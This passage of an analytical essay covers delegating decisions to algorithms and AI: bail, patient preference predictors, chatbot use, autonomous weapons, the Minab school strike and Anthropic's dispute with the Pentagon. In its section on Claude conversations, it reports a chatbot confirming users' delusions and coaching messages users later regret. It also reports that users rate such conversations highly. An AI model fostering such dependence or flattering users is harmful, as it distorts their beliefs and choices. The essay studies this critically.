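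For small loans, this probably isn't enough to justify having a person decide every time, since banks weren't especially merciful before they had computers. The case for a human decision is stronger when a refusal would shut someone out of work or housing, especially if several companies use the same software, because the others are then likely to refuse the applicant too.

### Human decisions as they are

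Writers who defend human judgement often have a good judge in mind. In "Refugee Roulette" (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that Colombians who sought asylum in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of success with one judge and a 5% chance with another. Someone refused asylum by the second judge may have had a hearing and a personal decision, but she would be right to feel that she had lost by chance.

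Human employers are biased too. In an experiment reported in "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to American employers and varied only the name. CVs with names common among white people got about 50% more calls than the same CVs with names common among Black people. Amazon's engineers could test their tool and find its bias, but it is much harder to find out why a particular manager didn't call an applicant.

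Woods (2022) argues that our bias against machines, which he calls "robophobia", is a problem because it gets people hurt, not because it is unfair to robots. He says we put up with enormous risks from other people and almost none from machines, and often prefer a person to a machine that performs better. He thinks it would be a mistake, for example, to reject self-driving cars because of a single fatal crash.

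He is surely right that some of the preference for humans does harm. But a preference isn't a bias just because it leads to less accurate decisions. A patient who wants to hear bad news from her doctor hasn't misunderstood anything. She would be biased if she falsely believed that the doctor made fewer mistakes, or if she condemned an error by software that she would have forgiven in a person. Even then, a stricter standard for machines can make sense, because one flaw in a widely used system may affect thousands of cases before anybody notices.

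### How fair do people find machine judges?

Experiments can help separate these possibilities. In "Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms" (2022), Gizem Yalcin and colleagues asked 1,822 people in two experiments about imaginary court cases. People accepted that an algorithm would be quicker and cheaper, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complicated.

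One explanation is that people assume the machine will make more mistakes. In "Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge controlled for this. They offered more than 200 students a free stress assessment and told them all that the provider, whether a doctor or a computer, had been right in about 82% to 85% of earlier cases. About 40% signed up when the provider was a doctor and 26% when it was a computer. Further studies suggested that people worried the computer would overlook what was unique about them. That supports Susienka's view that people want someone to consider them as individuals, although a stress assessment is very different from a prison sentence.

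"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, is less helpful to her. People in its two experiments also rated human judges as fairer on average. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the person a hearing and made its decision easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people thought the AI judge was at least as fair as a human one. The remaining preference for human judges had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether the judge had understood the person. If that is typical, much of the gap could disappear as people come to trust the machines' accuracy.

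Not everyone prefers human decision-makers. "In AI we trust?" (2020), by Theo Araujo and colleagues, found that 958 people in the Netherlands often rated an AI's decisions about media, health and justice as highly as an expert's, or higher. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She takes this as a sign of how little people trust their institutions.

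In "Humans versus machines" (2022), Christoph Kern and colleagues found that people considered an automated recommendation with a final human decision as fair as a decision made mainly by a human, and fairer than one made by an algorithm alone. A court could therefore satisfy the public by having a judge make the final decision, even if she only had time to agree with the algorithm.

These studies mostly asked people to imagine a case, and no participant was jailed as a result. They also can't settle the moral question, because people might be content with a procedure that wrongs them or resent one that treats them well. But the findings do show that it would be unwise to base a right to a human decision on the claim that everybody wants a human to decide.

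### When the judge doesn't know what is right

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) doubts the favourite arguments of both camps. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary judge, who has unlimited wisdom. Real judges are often unsure what they ought to do, even when they know all the facts. Cox calls this normative uncertainty and thinks both camps have overlooked it.

Supporters of human judges often argue that a court owes a defendant the reasons that actually led to its decision, not just a plausible justification. Modern machine learning can rarely guarantee such an explanation. Cox replies that a conscientious human judge can't generally guarantee one either.

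Suppose a judge has to decide whether to jail a man because of crimes he might commit. She thinks there is a 60% chance that preventing crime justifies this, in which case jailing him would be slightly better than releasing him, by 1 unit. She thinks there is a 40% chance that jailing people for what they might do is a serious injustice, in which case it would be worse by 10. The expected value of jailing him is

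0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

so she releases him. (This assumes that one can compare how much is at stake on different moral views, which many philosophers doubt.) Her written opinion will probably argue that jailing him would be unjust, which is a view that she thinks is more likely false than true. She isn't hiding a bad motive, but her stated reasons don't match how she decided.

A judge could write down her doubts instead, but judges seldom do, perhaps because a losing party would find it hard to accept that the court wasn't sure. The objection to human judges is weaker if they could explain themselves honestly, which they could if courts were willing to change their habits. Still, supporters of human judges can't defend them simply by pointing to the explanations courts give now.

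The same uncertainty is a problem for those who say people are owed only the better decision. They assume that somebody knows what "better" means, or that it's enough to pick a standard and build it in. If engineers gave a machine only the judge's more probable view, it would jail the man, because it wouldn't take into account how much worse the mistake would be if that view were wrong. It could also go wrong when the stakes are small. Suppose that, on the more probable view, it doesn't matter whether a man's prison is near his family, but on the other view a nearer prison is better. A sensible judge would choose the nearer prison, since it can't be worse and may be better. A machine that used only the more probable view might send him to either.

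Engineers can reply that they don't have to build in a single standard. Cox mentions work on machines that remain uncertain about what people want and can answer "I don't know". Part of her objection would not apply to such machines. But somebody would still have to decide how much confidence to place in each view, and no test could confirm that the choice was right.

Cox thinks the real choice is between resolving our uncertainty once, with a rule that covers many cases, and resolving it separately in each case. She doesn't claim to know which is better in general. There is no time for debate when a self-driving car is about to crash, so people have to settle on rules beforehand. But courts may exist partly to consider hard cases one at a time.

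Bail has cases of both sorts. Suppose reasonable judges set the threshold for jail anywhere from a 20% to an 80% risk of fleeing. They would all release a defendant below 20%, so a city could let software release him immediately. They would often disagree about defendants between the two figures, so a judge has something to decide in those cases. They would all jail defendants above 80%, so on Huq's reasoning a judge adds little. Susienka would still want a judge there, because these defendants are about to lose their freedom.

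## May people hand over decisions about their own lives?

Someone who asks an AI agent to plan her holiday has agreed to let it decide, unlike a defendant facing jail whose case is decided by software. If the hotel is terrible, she bears most of the consequences. Most people think adults may make their own mistakes, and trusting the wrong machine seems to be one of them. So anyone who objects to people delegating their own decisions has to show that they lose something by it even when they choose it freely.

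### The freedom to delegate

Philosophers usually understand autonomy as running one's life by one's own values, which doesn't require making every decision personally. A woman may let a fund manager invest her pension because she would rather spend the time with her children, and forcing her to study bonds would make it harder for her to live as she wants.

People can also delegate to stop themselves from going back on a decision. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, and to ignore him if he begged for release. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin uses this story in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) to argue that someone can give up his liberty for a while without giving up his autonomy. Similarly, when a gambler has his bank's software block payments to casinos, the software is still carrying out his decision if it keeps the block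 in place after he asks to remove it.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the freedom to run one's own life doesn't include selling oneself into slavery, because the seller uses his freedom once to give up all of it. Few people will sign such a contract with an AI agent, but someone who has let one manage her finances for ten years may no longer understand them well enough to take over again, even though she is free to cancel the subscription.

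Some choices also lose part of their value when somebody else makes them. T. M. Scanlon's example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is an anniversary present. A husband's present is partly meant to show what he thinks of his wife, and it can't show that if he didn't choose it, even though software that had read her messages might pick something she would like better. The same is true of a love letter or an apology, and the recipient may lose the most.

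This argument applies only to choices that are meant to express something, so it isn't an objection to letting a machine book flights. It also allows people to get help with expressive choices. A husband who asks a chatbot for 20 gift ideas and picks the one that reminds him of the couple's first holiday has still chosen the gift himself.

### Hard choices

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that some choices have no right answer for a machine to find. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies her argument to AI. Suppose Leila could become a musician or an accountant. Music would give her more artistic pleasure and accounting more financial security, and after long thought she can't say that either career is better. It is tempting to conclude that they are equally good, but a small improvement to one of them suggests otherwise:

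1. An accounting job that pays $500 a year more is better than the original accounting job.
2. If music and the original accounting job were equally good, the better-paid job would therefore be better than music.
3. But an extra $500 a year doesn't make accounting better than music.
4. So music and the original accounting job weren't equally good.

Chang concludes that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. She thinks they can still be compared. Leila can easily compare accounting with life as a dreadful musician whom nobody hires. If that life improved in tiny steps until it became the musical career she is considering, it would be odd for one of those steps to make comparison impossible. Chang gives an argument of this kind in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002).

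When options are on a par, the reasons Leila already has can't settle the matter. She has to commit herself to one option, for example by becoming someone who puts music before money, and this gives her a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives and people making hard choices to authors. He thinks people who delegate hard choices give up the power to shape who they are. He doesn't object to delegating high-stakes decisions as such, since people already let software trade shares and drive cars.

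One objection is that Leila may not know which career is better. If her estimate of their value could be wrong by the equivalent of $20,000 a year, another $500 shouldn't change her mind, even if one career really is better. A machine that knew more might then find the answer. Chang replies with the example of someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. She seems to know everything relevant, yet she may still find that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving the tea doesn't make it better than the coffee. This reply is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, because Leila has never lived either life, and a machine could at least tell her how many musicians with her training earn a living.

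The careers being on a par doesn't rule out letting a machine pick one. Leila could let software choose music and then commit herself to it, much as many people have embraced careers they fell into by accident, but she has to make that commitment herself. A greater danger is that she won't realise she has one to make. If a careers app scores music at 7.4 and accounting at 7.1, it seems to have found the answer, even though another equally reasonable weighting would have reversed the order. The app would be more useful if it displayed that neither option was clearly better.

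### Patients who can no longer choose

An unconscious patient can't make decisions, so somebody else has to. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married woman of 26 who suffered severe brain damage when her heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, and doctors asked her family whether to continue artificial feeding or let her die. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about what she would have wanted.

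In many countries, relatives are supposed to make a substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Relatives get the factual question wrong about a third of the time, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, and Earp and colleagues say that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

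Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical remedy in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about imaginary medical situations and look for links between their answers and traits such as age, gender and religion. If most young women in the survey didn't want long-term tube feeding, the resulting predictor would estimate that S wouldn't either. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a common objection that decisions about S should reflect her own values, not those of people who resemble her.

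Rid and Wendler then joined Earp and colleagues in proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would take a language model already trained on general text and train it further on material by or about the patient. This could include her emails, health records, answers to medical questionnaires, or choices in an app that made her trade one value against another. They could give her questionnaire answers more weight than her shopping history by showing them to the model more often. Doctors could ask the model which treatment she would want, how far she would want her family to decide, and how sure she would be.

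Nobody had built such a system when they proposed it. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that another team has since tested a similar prototype that uses different machine-learning methods. Two of the prototype's developers had earlier criticised the idea. It was right up to 70.6% of the time. If relatives are right about two thirds of the time, the gain is only about four percentage points, and the two figures come from different tests. Researchers also have to test predictors mainly on healthy people who imagine being ill, and who might choose differently if they really were.

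### Extending a patient's will or replacing it

There is a good case that a personalised predictor extends S's will, since it would work from things she wrote and chose. It might even point to its evidence, much as a good friend would remember and mention something she had said. In one example that Earp and colleagues quote, a predictor cites an old email in which a man said he would never want to live like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke.

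Some critics object that a machine can't appreciate the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If the patient had recently told her husband that she would refuse tube feeding, he could report it without understanding why. That is a fair answer, but he would be passing on a decision she had made, whereas the machine guesses at one she never made. Someone who could predict her vote with 99% accuracy would still have no right to cast it for her. A relative who is only guessing is in the same position as the machine. Neither guess is the patient's decision, though both may be evidence of what she wanted.

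Hard choices make prediction more difficult. If living on and dying would have been on a par for S, she would have had to commit herself to one of them, and she never did. There may then be no fact about what she would have chosen. An accurate predictor would indicate that her choice can't be determined, and her doctors would need another basis for deciding, such as her best interests. But language models can produce confident-sounding answers whatever the evidence, and Earp and colleagues want these systems to indicate how uncertain their predictions are before anyone uses them in a hospital.

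S's permission would make a large difference. Suppose she had asked, while she was well, for a predictor to decide for her, using her health records but not her old social media posts. Anyone who followed its prediction would then be carrying out her decision, as the sailors carried out Odysseus's. She would have chosen the policy, though not the particular result. More people may want such an arrangement than one would expect. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often relatives misjudge what patients want.

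Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggested using a predictor to fill in an advance directive while the patient can still read and correct it. This is probably the best use for a predictor, because the prediction becomes the patient's own decision once she has understood and approved it. She still has to read the directive properly, but she has more time for that than a doctor on a night shift.

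### Training a proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* reports on four workshops with 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over. Six of them couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them. The participants told an AI agent their preferences and considered whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. The agent's answers matched theirs 86.7% of the time.

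This figure can't be compared directly with the one-third error rate for relatives. The participants had only just told the agent what they cared about, while a real proxy may have to rely on a conversation from years ago. An agent could also score well by giving the answer that most people would give. Still, the study suggests that an agent can often apply stated values to a new situation. Participants disagreed about how such an agent should be used. Some wanted a tool to help them think, others wanted one to defend their wishes in a family dispute, and others would have let it act as their proxy if a person approved its decisions. The researchers favoured an advocate that would learn someone's values over the years and speak for them in care planning.

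### What people want to keep

Most delegation is much less dramatic. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 answers. For each task, they rated how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

| Area of life | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
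|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, and this was by far the strongest link. Those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do somewhat less, which fits the idea that some activities are worth doing oneself. But people's ratings of how much a task mattered to their identity or long-term well-being made no clear difference to how much they wanted the AI to do, once the researchers adjusted for their other answers. This is evidence against the expectation that people will want to keep the choices that shape who they are, but it is weak because the tasks were things like booking travel and searching for recipes, not choosing a career.

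The researchers conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", with the important decisions left to a person, but only 8.8% of usable written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. Demand for control may be higher, since the researchers didn't ask this question of people who wanted no AI involvement. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI, and about 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. People with less experience might want to keep more control.

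### The price of deciding

People can say in a survey that they want control without giving anything up for it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what people would give up to keep it. One player could choose a project and decide how much effort to put into it, which affected its chance of success, or could leave both choices to a second player with somewhat different interests. She could delegate on the condition that the second player put in a minimum effort. The lowest minimum she would accept was the point where she found keeping the decision and handing it over equally attractive.

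Each arrangement amounted to a lottery with known chances and prizes. The researchers also had the same people put a price on these lotteries when no right to decide came with them. At the point where a player didn't mind which arrangement she got,

value of the lottery when she decides + value of deciding = value of the lottery when she delegates.

If the first lottery was worth $100 to her and the second $116, she was giving up $16 to decide for herself. The actual premium averaged slightly over 16%, and a large majority of people put some value on deciding. The premium was higher when more money was at stake and, surprisingly, when the two players' interests were closer together, which is when delegating is safest. Some users may therefore be reluctant to delegate even to an AI agent whose goals fit theirs almost perfectly.

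But the second player was a person, so part of the premium may come from a dislike of depending on another person, and people might not mind depending on software. The experiment also can't show whether paying 16% more to make one's own decisions is a reasonable way to protect one's autonomy or just stubbornness.

### What people do with Claude

Some people who would say they want to stay in control give up much of that control when they use a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They don't count deferring to an AI as disempowerment in itself, so their definition allows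 for the free delegation that Dworkin defends.

A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe cases included a chatbot confirming a user's delusions, and a user relying on it for moral judgements or for decisions in many parts of her life. Anthropic puts the rates of severe cases at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

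Some users showed signs of actual harm. In about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%), they seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and then regretted it. Some said "It wasn't me", which is close to Scanlon's point about the anniversary present. The true number is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

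Anthropic was studying its own product and has an interest in low rates. Two of the four authors work there, Claude models classified the conversations, and outsiders can't read the transcripts. In a check, over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the human's, but that is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. But the researchers published their prompts so that others could study rival chatbots, and some of their findings are unflattering. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

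Perhaps the most worrying result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their approval fell well below average only when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. It stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its chatbot only on such ratings would teach it to encourage this kind of dependence. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score answers during training and found that its scores did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

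## May a machine decide to kill?

The freedom to run one's own life does not justify a general in delegating killing to a machine, because the people the weapon is aimed at have not agreed to it.

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. This is roughly the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can stop it.

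### An interceptor, a target list and a drone

A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. Its crew decide when to switch on an automatic interceptor and what kind of object it should treat as a threat. The system then picks out incoming missiles and fires at them, while an operator watches and can stop it. The crew have delegated each shot, but the targets are objects, and an interceptor that waited for permission might fire too late. Such systems can still kill people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

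Targeting software is used earlier in the process, to combine satellite images and other intelligence and nominate places or people to attack. An officer decides whether to approve each one. She has formal authority over every strike, but the software influences which targets she considers and what she knows about them. Haste and automation bias can leave her with little real authority.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol ten square kilometres for six hours and attack any adult carrying a rifle. He chooses the area, the time and the description, but not whom the drone kills. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

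Some weapons are harder to classify. If a drone pilot picks out a tank, and the drone steers itself for the last few hundred metres because the enemy is jamming its radio link, the pilot still decided to attack that tank. Under the directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous. The same is true if an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, but if she tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the targets.

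### What the rules of war require

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. Its main rules for choosing targets are distinction, proportionality and precautions, which a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out in detail. The United States never ratified that text but accepts the basic rules as binding custom.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. This is fairly easy with tanks but harder with people. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. An attacker may have to work out what someone means by a gesture, and when in doubt must treat the person as a civilian.

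Even good recognition software can mark more civilians than fighters for attack when fighters are rare. Suppose a town contains 100 fighters and 10,000 civilians, and the software recognises 95% of the fighters and mistakes 1% of the civilians for fighters. It will mark 95 fighters and 100 civilians.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can estimate that bombing a bridge would kill eight civilians at noon and one at midnight. But whether eight deaths are excessive depends on the bridge's military value, which depends on the commander's plans and may change by the hour. The law sets no ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage. A commander could set one for the weapon, much as a city council could set the weights in a bail algorithm, but she would have to do so before knowing what the weapon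 would find.

Precautions include doing everything feasible to check that a target is military, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties also apply to planning, so an army can breach them long before anyone fires.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that 123 children were killed. The Pentagon has not published the investigation, so the details come mainly from anonymous officials.

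The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2018, satellite images showed dividing walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. That database still listed the site as military in 2026.

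The military was using an AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, to process intelligence and help prepare targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't. Maven had also helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

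There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided to attack the school. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

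Outdated records can cause such a disaster without any AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on old maps and databases to locate a Yugoslav military agency. In 2026, AI seems to have added speed and misplaced confidence. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams had reviewed the site.

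A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, because it was an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it. Such tools might have helped in Minab, but only if they could find the analyst's note.

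### Would a robot obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He starts from how soldiers behave. In a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

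Soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and some want revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it could let a suspicious car approach a checkpoint when a soldier would shoot the driver. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the rules of war and blocks any that would break them. He claims that such robots could one day obey the law more often than people do, but not that they would be perfect.

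If Arkin is right, insisting on human soldiers would cost civilian lives. But the argument from fear supports taking soldiers out of danger, and remote control already does that. A drone pilot hundreds of miles away has little reason to fear for her life. Armies could also fit the governor to weapons that people fire, so that it could block an unlawful shot but never start an attack. That would keep much of the benefit he wants without delegating the decision to kill. The best remaining reasons for full autonomy are military. Enemies jam radio links, and people are often too slow.

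Robots would also tend to make similar mistakes. If the software misidentifies a farmer's hoe as a rifle, every drone that runs it may do the same. Tests can catch some of these flaws, but the enemy will be looking for new ones.

### Dignity and death by algorithm

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks it would be wrong to let Arkin's robots decide whom to kill, even if they worked as Arkin hopes. In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), he argues that a killing can be justified only if a person has considered whether to do it. He compares this with due process in court, which includes the right to ask an informed human whether a rule fits one's case.

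Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, called on countries in 2013 to suspend work on these weapons. He wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify using such weapons. He later argued that "death by algorithm" treats people as mere targets and leaves them unable to appeal to anyone's humanity.

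Soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires. In *Goodbye to All That* (1929), Robert Graves recalls that while sniping in the First World War, he saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

Sparrow's objection in "Killer Robots" is about responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires somebody to answer for such deaths, and he thinks nobody fairly could, which is the responsibility gap again. In "Robots and Respect" (2016), he concedes that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. But he also argues that even enemies must in some way acknowledge each other as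 persons, and that sending a robot to kill may fail to do this.

Pope Leo XIV takes a stricter view in *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage quoted by the American bishops' conference (USCCB), he writes that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems." People who aren't Catholic can accept this reasoning, which is close to Asaro's. Leo may not have had missile interceptors in mind, but that sentence makes no exception for them. Destroying an incoming missile is also irreversible, and waiting for a person to approve it could kill everyone on the ship.

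The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons violate human dignity in a way that other weapons don't. In "Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?" (2016), he questions whether it matters to the victims that no person was in control. An artillery shell can't recognise its victims as people, and the gunner may never see them. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the war, whereas a robot might hold its fire when a child approaches.

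Asaro could answer that the gunner considered this attack, at this place and time, while the drone's commander considered only a description. The difference is real, but it is one of degree. A gunner who shells a wood all night may know less about his victims than a commander who sends a drone to a military airfield for five minutes. The comparison with mines helps Asaro, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can.

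The dignity argument is therefore stronger against weapons that search a wide area for people matching a description and attack them than against autonomy in general. Even against those weapons, it has to be weighed against the lives they might save. A villager who had to choose between frightened soldiers and robots that killed half as many civilians might well choose the robots, and it would be hard to argue that she had misunderstood her own dignity.

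### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

The directive sets some firmer conditions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before deployment. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. Supervised interceptors that target objects to defend bases, ships or vehicles don't need these approvals, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive them for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

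Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the 2023 directive missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. One is the phrase about human judgement, which CNAS (2023), an American think tank, calls a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, not to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad.

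Flexible wording makes sense because a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts people shouldn't need the same amount of supervision. But if the policy never specifies how much human judgement is appropriate for each, it is hard to show that anyone has broken it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI wasn't reliable enough to control them and that proper safeguards didn't exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve the weapons' reliability, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

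The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reports. The Pentagon maintained that it needed Claude for every lawful use and that a private company shouldn't interfere in the chain of command.

The two sides could disagree even if neither wanted Claude to run these weapons yet, because a promise to stay within the law would have left that option open. No treaty specifically bans such weapons, and the Pentagon's own directive lets it build them after a review. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the compromise wording the Pentagon offered would let it disregard the safeguards "at will". The Pentagon had a reasonable worry too, because an unelected supplier that can decide which missions its product supports has some real authority over them.

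On 3 March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the designation that was struck down requires a bad motive, but the appeals court majority read the other law as not requiring one.

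The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic was able to train its restrictions into the model. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

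The majority treated Claude's ability to refuse as a danger, whereas human agents' willingness to refuse was a safeguard in the die-rolling experiments. Refusal can be both. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but Anthropic's restrictions also covered some lawful ones, and a commander needs to know before a battle which orders her equipment will carry out.

### The talks in Geneva

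Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal.

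The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. Human Rights Watch accused governments of "pushing the can down the road", according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

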